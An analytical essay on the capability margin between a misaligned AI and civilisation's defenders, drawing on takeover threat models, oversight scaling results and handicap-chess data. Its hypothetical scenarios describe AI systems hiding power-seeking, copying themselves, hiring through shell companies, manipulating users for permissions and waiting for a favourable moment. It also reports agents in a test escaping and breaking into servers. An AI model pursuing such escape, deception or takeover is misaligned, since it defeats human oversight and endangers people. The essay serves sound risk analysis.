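# The capability margin between a misaligned AI system and the rest of civilization

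## The question and the terms it needs

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Much of the writing on risk from such systems is about how likely someone is to build one and put it to use. A separate question is whether the harm from a misaligned system already in use would stay limited or grow into a catastrophe. The answer depends partly on the capability margin, which is how far the system's ability to get its way against resistance exceeds the ability of everyone else, human or machine, to stop it.

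Suppose a company has an AI system run its servers, and training has left the system with an unintended goal of holding on to as much computing power as it can. The system is decent at programming but poor at strategy. It rents extra machines on the company's account and copies itself onto them. The bill triggers an alert, the security team revokes the system's credentials and wipes the machines, and the company loses a weekend of work and some money.

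Suppose now that the company and the goal are the same, but the system plans better than any government. It foresees the alarm, so it rents nothing on the company's account. It earns money through firms that look ordinary, finds software flaws that no one else has found, and does its official job so well that customers ask for more of it. By the time anyone wants to switch it off, the data centres, the power supply and many officials depend on it. The outcome is different only because the margin has changed.

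Most of the hard cases lie between these two. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, points out that there is a wide range of capability between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable", and that a misaligned system could fall anywhere in it. A system that easily outperforms the best individual worker might not outperform the best organisations using the best technology of their day.

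### Terms

Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment, a fault in a system's objectives, from malfunction, a fault in its competence at pursuing them. People blur the two in everyday usage. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has malfunctioned, while one that quietly moves the profits into its own account is misaligned. He compares the two failures to an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the firm. The distinction matters for the margin because more skill tends to cure malfunction and make misalignment worse.

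*Deployment* means putting a system to real work, inside its developer or outside, with access to tools and other systems. A laboratory that lets a model write and run code on its own research cluster has deployed it, even if no customer sees it. A system may also break out of a training environment and gain influence that no one chose to give it, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in a test at OpenAI reached the internet and broke into another company's servers. Once a system has escaped, it is in much the same position as one that somebody released.

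The *defending side* consists of the people, institutions and AI systems that would resist a misaligned system, along with their resources. In the server example, it includes the security team, the cloud provider that can cut off a rented machine, the police, and any monitoring software that flags an odd login. Its strength can change over time. Carlsmith expects that by the time the world faces power-seeking systems, it will be much better at detecting and constraining bad AI behaviour than it was in 2021, partly because people will have other AI systems to help them. He also says that several misaligned systems with different goals might obstruct one another or cooperate, so it is not obvious in advance which AI systems belong on the defending side.

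*Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will. A group of AI systems would have taken over if it ran the armies, power grids and chip factories, and no election or strike could dislodge it. The group need not have a single leader. Carlsmith draws an analogy with chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world is run even though no one person or institution rules it. If humanity knowingly decided to share power with AI systems, that would not be a takeover, because it would not be against humanity's will.

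*Catastrophe* is the wider term, and covers takeover, extinction and comparable irreversible harm. A system can cause a catastrophe without gaining anything from it. For example, an engineered pandemic that permanently ended civilisation would count even if the AI system that released it was destroyed along with the data centres it ran on.

That possibility puts some pressure on the best-known term in the field. A *decisive strategic advantage*, in the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses that the notion is relative to the agent's situation. A modern air force might have dominated the world of the year 1000, for instance, and no single one dominates the world today. The entry adds that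 domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since a ruler has to withstand every later attack as well. (The advantage also comes in different kinds, according to who holds it and over whom.)

Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, treats the gap between the two bars as a reason not to focus only on domination. He adds a lower bar, the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. His post on the same work, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), gives the example of an AI system that acts too early and whose plan kills hundreds of millions of people. This standard is looser than irreversible harm, because civilisation might recover from such a loss. But his point also applies to irreversible harm, since anyone who asks only whether an AI system could rule the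 world will miss some of the ways it could cause such harm.

The last term is *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff would be fast if AI systems went from matching a good engineer to outclassing whole research institutes within a month, and slow if the same change took twenty years. People often confuse speed with other things. Carlsmith distinguishes it from concentration (one actor ends up far ahead of the rest), discontinuity (progress breaks sharply with the earlier trend), and self-improvement (AI systems do the improving). A very fast takeoff could still leave a dozen developers with about equally capable systems, all far ahead of unaided humans.

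### Three questions in place of one

"How likely is an AI catastrophe?" combines several questions, which conditional probability can separate. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Suppose burglars try 20 of the 1,000 houses in a town and get into 5 of them. The chance that a randomly chosen house was broken into is 5 in 1,000. The chance of a break-in *given* an attempt is 5 in 20, or one in four, which is much more useful to someone choosing a lock.

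The same treatment splits the risk from a misaligned system into three parts:

- Will anyone deploy a misaligned system?
- If so, will it attempt something catastrophic?
- If it does, will the attempt succeed?

With a vertical bar for "given", the probability of a catastrophe by this route is

P(deployment) × P(attempt | deployment) × P(success | attempt and deployment).

"Success" has a slightly grim meaning here. The attempt succeeds if the catastrophe happens, whether or not the system gets anything out of it.

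The deployment question has its own literature, which covers training methods, testing and commercial pressure. Capability somewhat affects the answer, because a system that is good at deception may pass tests it should fail. But the three parts are separate enough that one can assume deployment and study the other two. Someone who thinks misaligned deployment is very unlikely can still want to know how bad it would be.

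The margin bears directly on the success question. In Carlsmith's account, the outcome of any bid for power depends on the system's capability and on the strength of the constraints and opposition it faces. A system that is a superb hacker by the standards of the year when someone writes a threat assessment may still fail against the defences of its own time. Carlsmith calls it *correction* when people notice a bid for power and stop it. Correction can be trivial, as when a laboratory catches a model trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a model has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

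The margin affects the attempt question less directly, through the system's own estimate of its chances. Carlsmith notes that systems with more strategic sophistication are less likely to make bids for power that are likely to fail. A misaligned system might behave well long after its deployment because open defiance is not yet worth the risk of detection, then change course when conditions shift, for example after other misaligned systems have disrupted society. Since the attempt depends on the margin as the system judges it, a system that overestimates itself may act too early and fail.

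The attempt question depends on more than the margin. Some misaligned systems may never encounter the circumstances that would prompt them to seek power. Others may have smaller aims. Sotala suggests that a system which defects from its creators might only want more autonomy, or a position from which it can fend off takeover by a stronger AI system. That is less ambitious than ruling the world and could require a much smaller margin.

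The margin affects both questions, so their answers are not independent. If all misaligned systems judged their own strength well and moved only when they expected to win, attempts would be rare and most would succeed. A long quiet period would then be weak evidence of safety. If the systems judged their strength poorly, people would see many attempts, and most would fail. So one cannot apply the failure rate of clumsy early attempts to later ones, which may come from systems that waited.

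Anyone who puts numbers on the three parts risks treating them as less correlated than they are. Carlsmith warns that people make this mistake because they find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps of an argument have come true. An estimate of whether an attempt would succeed should assume a world in which developers have already missed the problem or gone ahead despite it, and in which a system has already begun its attempt. That world may well have weaker defences than today's world with one misaligned system added.

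### Where the question came from

The fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers whether a single AI project will get to dictate the future, and ties the answer to how far the leading project is ahead. Katja Grace (2014) summarizes the chapter's reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*, written for an online reading group. A project gains a decisive strategic advantage if the gap between its capability and that of other projects is big enough, and a faster takeoff makes the gap bigger. Leading projects in the past were often only months or years ahead of the next. But if progress keeps accelerating, even a short lead can be enough, because a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

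Two doubts appeared alongside that summary. In a guest contribution, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to become dominant, so anyone who expects AI to be different needs to explain why. Grace herself observed that AI systems can be highly capable without having a strategic advantage. Copies of one AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity but answer to thousands of different owners, as copies of most software do. The copies would then have no advantage as a group, because they would not act together.

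Bostrom's framing compares projects with one another and lets world domination follow from a large enough lead. Carlsmith, writing seven years later, made the last stretch into a premise that needs its own defence. His argument has six steps, all to be completed by 2070, and each from the second onwards is conditional on those before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks which bring power, that plan, and that understand what gaining power would do for their plans.
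2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, yet look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, with high impact: together they cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking scales until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
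6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which is to say a drastic cut in how good humanity's future could realistically be.

The fifth step is the scaling premise, where the capability margin matters most. The premise concerns power-seeking "in aggregate", so many moderately capable systems could satisfy it together. Carlsmith does not assume a fast takeoff or a single dominant system. He also does not treat the step as automatic. Getting and keeping power on a large scale takes computing hardware, money, secrecy and some control over human labour or automated factories, and a misaligned system may find any of these hard to get.

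His steps do not line up exactly with the three questions above. The first three concern deployment. The fourth covers the attempt, but it also requires considerable success, since its threshold is a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Bids for power that a security team quickly stops never reach the fifth premise. The probability of that premise is therefore the chance that humanity loses power for good given that misaligned systems have already done enormous damage, and it could be much higher than the chance that any particular attempt succeeds. An appendix to the report has a shorter version of the argument, which combines the fourth and fifth steps into the single premise that deployed misaligned systems will disempower humanity. That version avoids the awkward damage threshold, but it no longer separates the systems that never try from the ones that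 try and fail.

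## What the capability margin is and how it can be measured

The first step of Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists his examples: scientific research, business, military and political strategy, engineering, and persuasion or manipulation. The capability margin measures whether a system would prevail against everyone who tried to stop it, and outperforming the best humans at these tasks does not settle that.

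The capability margin is the amount by which a misaligned AI system's ability to achieve a particular aim against resistance exceeds the defending side's ability to stop it at a given time. Each side's ability includes the resources and access it has or can get in time to use. The margin depends on the aim, since a system that could easily steal a million dollars might be unable to run a country. A full statement of the margin therefore names the system, its aim, the defending side and the date.

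### Absolute capability, benchmark gaps and permissions

A system's absolute capability, meaning what it can do regardless of who opposes it, is not enough to judge the risk it poses. Sotala gives the example of biological warfare, where the skill an attacker needs to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are. Bostrom also defines his six "superpowers" in relative terms. A skill counts as one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. *Superintelligence 8*, from a reading group, lists the six as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

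The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the same post quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection means that nobody can infer a system's margin from its intelligence alone, though it doesn't show that intelligence counts for little.

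A benchmark gap is the difference between two scores on a test. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. He also points to a gap between capability and reliability, which matters a great deal for a system that has to stay hidden. If the system has a 99% chance of going unnoticed on any one day, and the days are independent, its chance of going unnoticed for a hundred days is about 37%. A test of whether it can evade a monitor once would not measure that reliability.

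Some tests come closer than exams to measuring the margin. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI models on 29 tasks, which cover misaligned motive, capability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring. The paper reports that the scores reliably predict how often each model fails in simulated risk scenarios. This could be checked only in contained simulations, because a real loss of control would become fully observable only after containment had failed. The scores also include motive, which is not part of the margin, and they leave out the particular people and institutions that the model would face.

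A system's permissions are easier to observe than its skills. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, separate a system's capabilities and propensities from the circumstances of its use, which they divide into the deployment context, the "affordances" (resources and opportunities for affecting the world) and the permissions to use them. The same model might answer customers' questions in one deployment and control part of a power grid in another, with a very different margin in each.

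A system's permissions can change. The defending side can revoke them, and the system may acquire others that nobody intended to give it. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. Permissions can also make skill unnecessary. Sotala notes that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence. An AI system in that position would have a large margin for causing a catastrophe but possibly a negative one for takeover.

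### What makes each side strong

The skills that matter most are those for achieving goals despite opposition from other people. The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* calls an AI agent "strategically superhuman" if it is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. In the post, this means the skills of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. These include predicting what people and groups will do, persuading and delegating, building coalitions, and planning over years while adjusting to events. Many other skills are dispensable, because a system that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube, for example, can pay or persuade somebody to solve it.

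*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise separates strategic competence from task capability. Finding a flaw in a bank's software is a technical task. It takes strategic competence to foresee that the bank will freeze the accounts and call the police, and to have another plan ready. Defenders need the same kind of judgement, for instance to recognise that a series of small thefts is part of one larger plan.

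Speed and numbers can partly make up for weaker judgement, but one can't always substitute for the other. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. Extra copies help most when the work splits into parts that can be done separately, and the copies then have to communicate. A reader of that post claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand or more between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Under either explanation, ten times as many minds may not get ten times as much done.

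Coordination is probably the defending side's most variable asset. That side has billions of people, but companies and governments react more slowly than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but the company's thinking about procedures and incentives happened months or years earlier, and it may have no procedure for a new kind of theft. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society can keep its equipment, expertise and knowledge but lose the ability to mobilise them, for example when communications fail during a crisis.

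The capability margin also depends on resources and access, meaning money, computing hardware, passwords, factories, and people willing to follow instructions. One commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* imagined a small agent on a laptop with hardly any money, and assumed humanity would survive it. The author agreed that such an agent is not strategically superhuman unless it has the resources to act on the scale of the most capable human groups. The commenter thought even those groups are not very powerful without many resources, but that a system with better strategy than humans and $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage".

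Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, treats knowledge as another separate factor. He divides an agent's competence into what it achieves by discovering things, by following existing know-how, and simply by controlling something. Knowledge limits what intelligence can do, and control limits what both can do. A mediocre system with a good manual and the right passwords can start immediately, whereas a brilliant one without the relevant facts has to run experiments first, which take time however intelligent it is.

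### Weak steps and outstanding skills

AI systems tend to be much better at some things than at others, so how much a weak skill matters depends on the system's plan. Luuk describes a fast catastrophe as a chain of conditions. A superintelligent system must exist, have the necessary knowledge or get it quickly, turn that knowledge into control quickly, and then misuse what it has. If the system needs months of laboratory work to get the knowledge, the catastrophe won't be fast, even if the system is brilliant at everything else.

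Sotala's idea of "crucial capabilities" points the other way. A system might be dangerous because of one outstanding skill, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, while remaining unimpressive elsewhere. The two ideas are compatible, because each plan is a chain but there may be many plans. A simple model puts them together. For each step of a plan, take the system's ability at that step minus the defending side's ability to block it. The margin of the plan is the smallest of these differences, and the overall margin is the largest among the plans that the system could find:

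margin = max over plans ( min over steps ( ability − resistance ) )

Suppose an AI system is trying to control so many computers that nobody can shut it down. On a common scale, its margin is +5 for hacking, +3 for moving money, and −2 for persuasion. One plan is to persuade a cloud provider to give it the machines, which has a margin of −2. Another is to break into bank accounts and rent machines through shell companies. The weakest step in that plan is moving the money, so the plan's margin is +3. The system's overall margin is also +3, because this is the better of its two plans. Training the cloud provider's staff better would not lower that margin. If banks improved their checks enough to turn the +3 into −1, both plans would fail, even if the system got better at hacking.

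The model doesn't account for whether a system can retry a failed step or is caught the first time. It also leaves out ways to get around a weakness. A system can sometimes hire people, and *Superintelligence 8* notes that strong AI research skills might allow a system to build its own social skills. The model also assumes a common scale on which to subtract resistance from ability, and it is far from clear that one exists.

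### Differences, ratios, months and probabilities

Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar subtraction for what they call the capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap between the two is close to the capability margin but broader, because it also covers accidents and human misuse, which can happen without any AI system working against its overseers. The gap includes only prevention, and a society's ability to survive and recover is accounted for separately.

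Neither an AI system's capability nor society's ability to withstand it has an agreed scalar measure, and rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable. Suppose an AI system succeeds in 80% of test break-ins, while a company passes 70% of the checks in a security audit. Subtracting gives a gap of 10 percentage points. If the auditors then wrote harder checks and the company passed only 40%, the gap would grow to 40 points, although neither the system nor the company had changed. A proper comparison would have to express capability as the demands it puts on particular safeguards, and then assess how well those safeguards meet them.

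Even on a sound scale, a single total can mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that improvements elsewhere could hide inadequate protection in one critical channel, as excellent network security might hide a badly guarded laboratory. The direction of change is also a poor guide to safety, since a growing gap may stay within safe limits for some time and a shrinking one may still be far too wide. They therefore treat the equation as conceptual notation and would usually keep a separate requirement for each way of failing.

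The capability margin can be expressed in several units, which can give quite different impressions of the same facts. Suppose a misaligned system solves 90 of the 100 problems in a hacking test, and the best defending system solves 60. The difference is 30 problems. The ratio of successes is 1.5, while the ratio of failures is 4 (40 against 10). If the defenders' systems improve by five problems a month, they will match the misaligned system's current score in six months. None of these figures is the probability that the misaligned system would break into a real network.

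A score difference depends on the test, and a test with a maximum score cannot measure ability beyond that maximum. A perfect score would put the misaligned system 40 problems ahead, whether it was slightly or vastly better than the test required. The time to catch up is easier to picture, but its significance depends on how fast the leader is moving and what it can do in the meantime. A lead counted in ideas can also differ from one counted in clock time. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest comparing the interval between consequential changes to deployed systems with the time people need to assess such a change and respond. When assessment and response take longer than that interval, existing safeguards have to cope with systems that nobody has tested them on.

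Ratios need more care because the ratio between the same two agents depends on how many ideas are productive, as Luuk's simulations show. His agents search for useful discoveries among many possible ideas, of which a fraction r are productive. An agent of intelligence β picks the best productive idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of picking a productive idea is β + (1 − β)r. If half the ideas are productive, an agent with β = 0.9 has a chance of 0.95 and one with β = 0.1 has a chance of 0.55, so the first is about 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in ten is productive, the chances are 0.91 and 0.19, and the ratio is about 4.8. As productive ideas become rarer, the ratio approaches its upper limit of 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1.

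This ceiling exists because Luuk defines intelligence as the probability of choosing well and assumes that every agent needs the same time to test an idea. A system that could design quicker tests would not be limited by it. His results are more useful as a warning about what a ratio leaves out. In one digital scenario, the more intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the other, but only 2.8 times as fast when Luuk made some steps wait for authorisation. The same wait added to both times shrinks their ratio. If one agent needs 90 hours and another 10, the ratio is 9, but a 50-hour wait for each makes it 140 to 60, or about 2.3. The ratio also doesn't measure how long the work takes. Even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one, mainly because each physical test took a hundred times as long. In a slow field, opponents may have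 years to notice a misaligned system even if it has a ninefold advantage.

The probability of winning is the measure closest to what people care about, because it combines the effects of skill, resources, defences and luck, but it has to refer to a particular contest. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rated language models in games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat oversight, using chess-style ratings that convert a difference into a win probability. For the same 400-point gap in general ability, and with intermediate overseers to help, the paper estimated that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape and 51.7% of the time in a debate, the lowest and highest rates among its games. A probability near 0% or 100% also reveals little about the size of the margin. A system with a 99.9% chance of success might be just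 strong enough for the task or a thousand times stronger than necessary, and the difference would matter as soon as the defences improved.

### Four hard cases

A system that is superhuman at hacking but mediocre at persuasion may have a large margin for disabling a hospital's computers and a negative one for winning an election. For aims between those, the margin depends on whether hacking can replace persuasion. The system could use stolen money to hire people for ordinary jobs without telling them what the jobs were for, and mediocre persuasion might be enough for that. It would probably not be enough to keep an army loyal after people discovered who was paying.

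A million copies of a model are more capable than one copy at tasks that are easy to split up, such as searching a million programs for flaws, but they may all make the same mistake on a problem that needs one good decision. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the number of copies as a measure of effective capability because copies need hardware, may coordinate badly and may share vulnerabilities. A trick that let defenders reliably expose one copy might also expose the rest. The number of copies also means little if they work for different owners, as in Grace's example.

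When attackers and defenders use the same model, the gap between their benchmark scores is zero, but the capability margin can still be nonzero. Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as an overseer and as an adversary, because a model's ability in one role did not determine its ability in the other. In their game of hiding a malicious flaw in a program, even the strongest adversaries did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. In a large company's network, the attacker may have the easier job because one unguarded entrance is enough, but the defenders may have more computers and the legal right to inspect everything.

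*Not all capabilities will be created equal* accepts that better-equipped humans could in principle stay ahead of AI systems indefinitely, but does not rely on this, because AI systems could use many of the same aids. If both sides use the same model and it is misaligned, the defenders' copies may not be on the defenders' side.

The last case is an unreleased model that only its developer has. Such a model has one margin for escaping and another for whatever it tries next. Its lead over released models shows how far behind outsiders are, but the first people who would have to stop it are the developer's own staff, who can read its logs and cut its power. Its access may be narrow but valuable, since the developer's network may hold the code and hardware for building its successors. Stix and colleagues count AI research and development among the high-stakes deployment contexts. If the model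 escaped, it would face people who had never tested their defences against it, but it would lose whatever the developer's network had given it.

### The margin at deployment and the largest margin later

The escape shows that a margin can change while the model stays the same. If M(t) is the margin for some aim at time t, the margin at deployment is the value of M when the system starts work, and the largest later margin is the highest value M reaches afterwards. A system might start at −3, acquire money and machines and reach +1 a year later, then fall back to −2 when its opponents adopt better tools. An attempt at the aim would probably fail at −3 or −2 but might succeed at +1.

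Bostrom's takeover scenario, as *Superintelligence 8* summarizes it, depends on the AI system's capability margin rising over time. On the first day, its margin for takeover could be far below zero. The system at first helps the researchers who are improving it, then becomes the main force in its own improvement, and perhaps develops all the superpowers it lacked. It then prepares in secret and acts openly only afterwards.

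What other people do can also raise the margin. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have acquired, or could independently acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control if something triggers one. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push society towards that state as organisations give AI systems more consequential work. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that wars not involving great powers could make it difficult or costly to detect and contain a misaligned system. It presents this as a hypothesis and concedes that the evidence is thinner than for the other dangers of such wars that it studies.

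A test before release can at best estimate the margin at deployment, for the copies and permissions the developer has planned. The largest margin the system later reaches depends on what it acquires, how its opponents change, and whether anyone stops it while the margin is still growing, for example by switching it off.

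## How the probability of catastrophe changes with the margin

Knowing a system's capability margin exactly is not enough to know how likely the system is to win, because weaker sides sometimes win matches, lawsuits and wars. A curve that gives the probability of success P for each margin m shows how often that happens, and two curves can give very different risks for the same margin. In the calculations below, catastrophe means takeover.

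### Three curves

The simplest curve is a step, where P is 0 when m is below some threshold and 1 when it is above. On this curve, luck plays no part, and extra effort by either side changes the outcome only if it moves m across the threshold. People who call a fight against superintelligence hopeless often seem to assume a step, and so do people who think a system slightly short of the required strength is harmless.

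Chess ratings use a gentler curve, called logistic:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−m/400))

Here m is one player's rating minus the other's. Equal players each have a 50% chance of winning. A player 400 points behind has a 9% chance, one 800 points behind has 1%, and one 400 points ahead has 91%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by ten. The curve never reaches 0 or 1, so it assumes that luck can always affect the result. It has no separate term for effort, because a rating reflects how well a player usually does when trying. P is strictly an expected score, since chess players count a draw as half a win.

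The 400 is a chess convention, and nobody has rated AI systems against civilisation on the same scale. If it were 40 instead, the curve would be almost a step. A side 40 points behind would have a 9% chance of winning, and a side 400 points behind about one chance in ten billion.

Economists who study conflict use a *contest success function*, which turns the effort each side puts in into its chance of winning. Gordon Tullock's version is

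P = A^r / (A^r + D^r)

where A is the attacker's effort, D is the defender's, and r says how decisive effort is. When r = 1 the contest works like a raffle in which effort buys tickets. An attacker who puts in a tenth of the defender's effort has 1 ticket out of 11, or a 9% chance. When r = 2 the same attacker has 1 chance in 101. As r grows the function approaches a step, and at r = 0 the outcome is a coin toss however hard anyone tries.

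Jack Hirshleifer compared Tullock's version with one that depends on the difference between the two efforts. The two give different results when both sides grow by the same amount. If 10 burglars face 20 guards, Tullock's version with r = 1 gives the burglars a 33% chance of winning. If 1,010 burglars face 1,020 guards, it gives them nearly 50%, because the ratio of guards to burglars has fallen from two to one to almost one to one. The difference version gives the burglars the same chance in both cases, because the guards outnumber them by 10 each time.

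Hirshleifer's difference version has the same logistic shape as the chess curve. Tullock's version becomes the chess curve if m = 400 × r × log10(A/D). With r = 1, a tenfold advantage in effort then equals 400 points. Much of the difference between these curves therefore comes from how the margin is measured.

The contest function also treats effort as a choice. Suppose r = 1, and a misaligned system puts as much effort into a break-in as the one security team on duty puts into stopping it. The system then has a 50% chance of success. If the defending side realises what is happening and puts in ten times as much effort, the chance falls to 9%. Armies and budgets add to D only if someone mobilises them, which is one reason a system would want to stay hidden.

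### Why an average margin misleads

Suppose one expert is certain that a system's margin is −400 on the chess scale, which gives the system a 9% chance of success. A second expert is unsure and gives even odds to −800 and 0. Her probability of success is the average of 1% and 50%, or about 25%. That is nearly three times the first expert's figure, although both would report the same average estimate of the margin, −400.

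Uncertainty about the margin raises the chance of catastrophe for a system that is well behind. The chance is already close to zero, so it can't fall much if the margin turns out lower than expected, but it can rise a lot if the margin turns out higher. For a system that is ahead, uncertainty lowers the chance. A margin known to be +400 gives 91%, while even odds of 0 and +800 give about 75%. The effect can be larger if the curve is a step with its threshold at zero. In that case a margin known to be −400 gives no risk, while even odds of −900 and +100, which have the same average, give 50%.

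Anyone who wants a probability should therefore average the probabilities at each possible margin, not the margins themselves. This matters because nobody can yet measure margins precisely. A regulator who replaces a range of possible margins with its midpoint will understate the danger from systems that are probably behind the rest of civilization. A better test might move the second expert's estimate from 25% to 1% or 50%, and either would be more useful to the regulator.

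A margin that varies over time creates a similar problem. If a system's margin is −800 for half the year and 0 for the other half, an attempt on a random day has about a 25% chance of success. If the system can tell when its margin is 0 and waits until then to act, its chance is 50%.

### Handicap chess

Handicap chess is one of the few contests that provide data on how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. The stronger player starts without some pieces, such as the queen in a game at "queen odds". In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes a series of such games he played against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. He puts his own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549. With full sets of pieces, the chess rating formula gives him a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning. He calls such estimates crude for very large rating gaps and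 thinks his real chance would be lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

One player won about 90% of his games against Stockfish when it played without its queen, and about half when it played without its two bishops. When it played without a rook, he lost about 20 games before he drew one, and he needed about 30 more before he won one.

He swapped pieces whenever he could. On the usual count (a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1), he started the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. Once both sides had lost all their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

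The rook games suggest that a resource may be worth much less than its nominal value if it only becomes useful late. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in the corner and is usually most useful late in the game. During the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and by the time his extra rook mattered, he had usually lost most of his advantage.

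The experiment is titotal's reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity facing a far more capable AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because one can't expect to beat a superior opponent. Titotal points out that, by the same reasoning, Stockfish should beat him even when it plays without its queen, but it doesn't.

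Stockfish was a poor choice for measuring what skill can do, however. Ordinary chess programs choose moves that work best against an opponent who plays about as well as they do. A program playing without a queen therefore rates every move as losing, and it has little basis for choosing the moves that a human would find difficult. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a way round this for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program. The method examines the opponent's possible replies for a limited number of steps, then freezes the estimate of how often the opponent will choose each one. The program can then analyse its own moves in more depth while still allowing for human-like mistakes.

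He compared the two approaches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search, win rate | Search that expects mistakes, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Past a certain point, more computation made the ordinary program worse at playing from a disadvantage, while the program that expected its opponent to make mistakes kept improving. So in these games, much of the benefit of extra computation depended on having a realistic model of the opponent.

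Strong humans have done much worse in handicap games since people began training and tuning Leela for them. When titotal ran his experiment, he could cite a grandmaster who had scored 80% against the program Komodo when it gave up a knight. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, played 16 fast games against Leela at knight odds. He won one, drew two and lost 13, according to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman in the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version. Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 when Leela gave up a rook, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster still.

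In March 2026 Kaufman, who runs the handicap programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. Leela played without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster, after which Kaufman gave the humans one extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster, was the first to win the challenge, several days later, by 20 to 14. He too had a losing record on his first day.

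Time makes a big difference to all these results. In slow games in January 2025, the 60-year-old grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat Leela 4.5–3.5 at knight odds, as VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reported. He had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela always moved at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a larger test that November, in which the humans had 90 minutes a game. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. On the chess curve, that score corresponds to a rating of 2,321 for Leela. In fast games at the same handicap, its results against top-50 players gave 2,909.

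That difference of about 600 points turns an even contest into one that the stronger side wins 97% of the time. The humans had the same extra rook in both kinds of game, and mainly their thinking time changed. The comparison is rough because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings.

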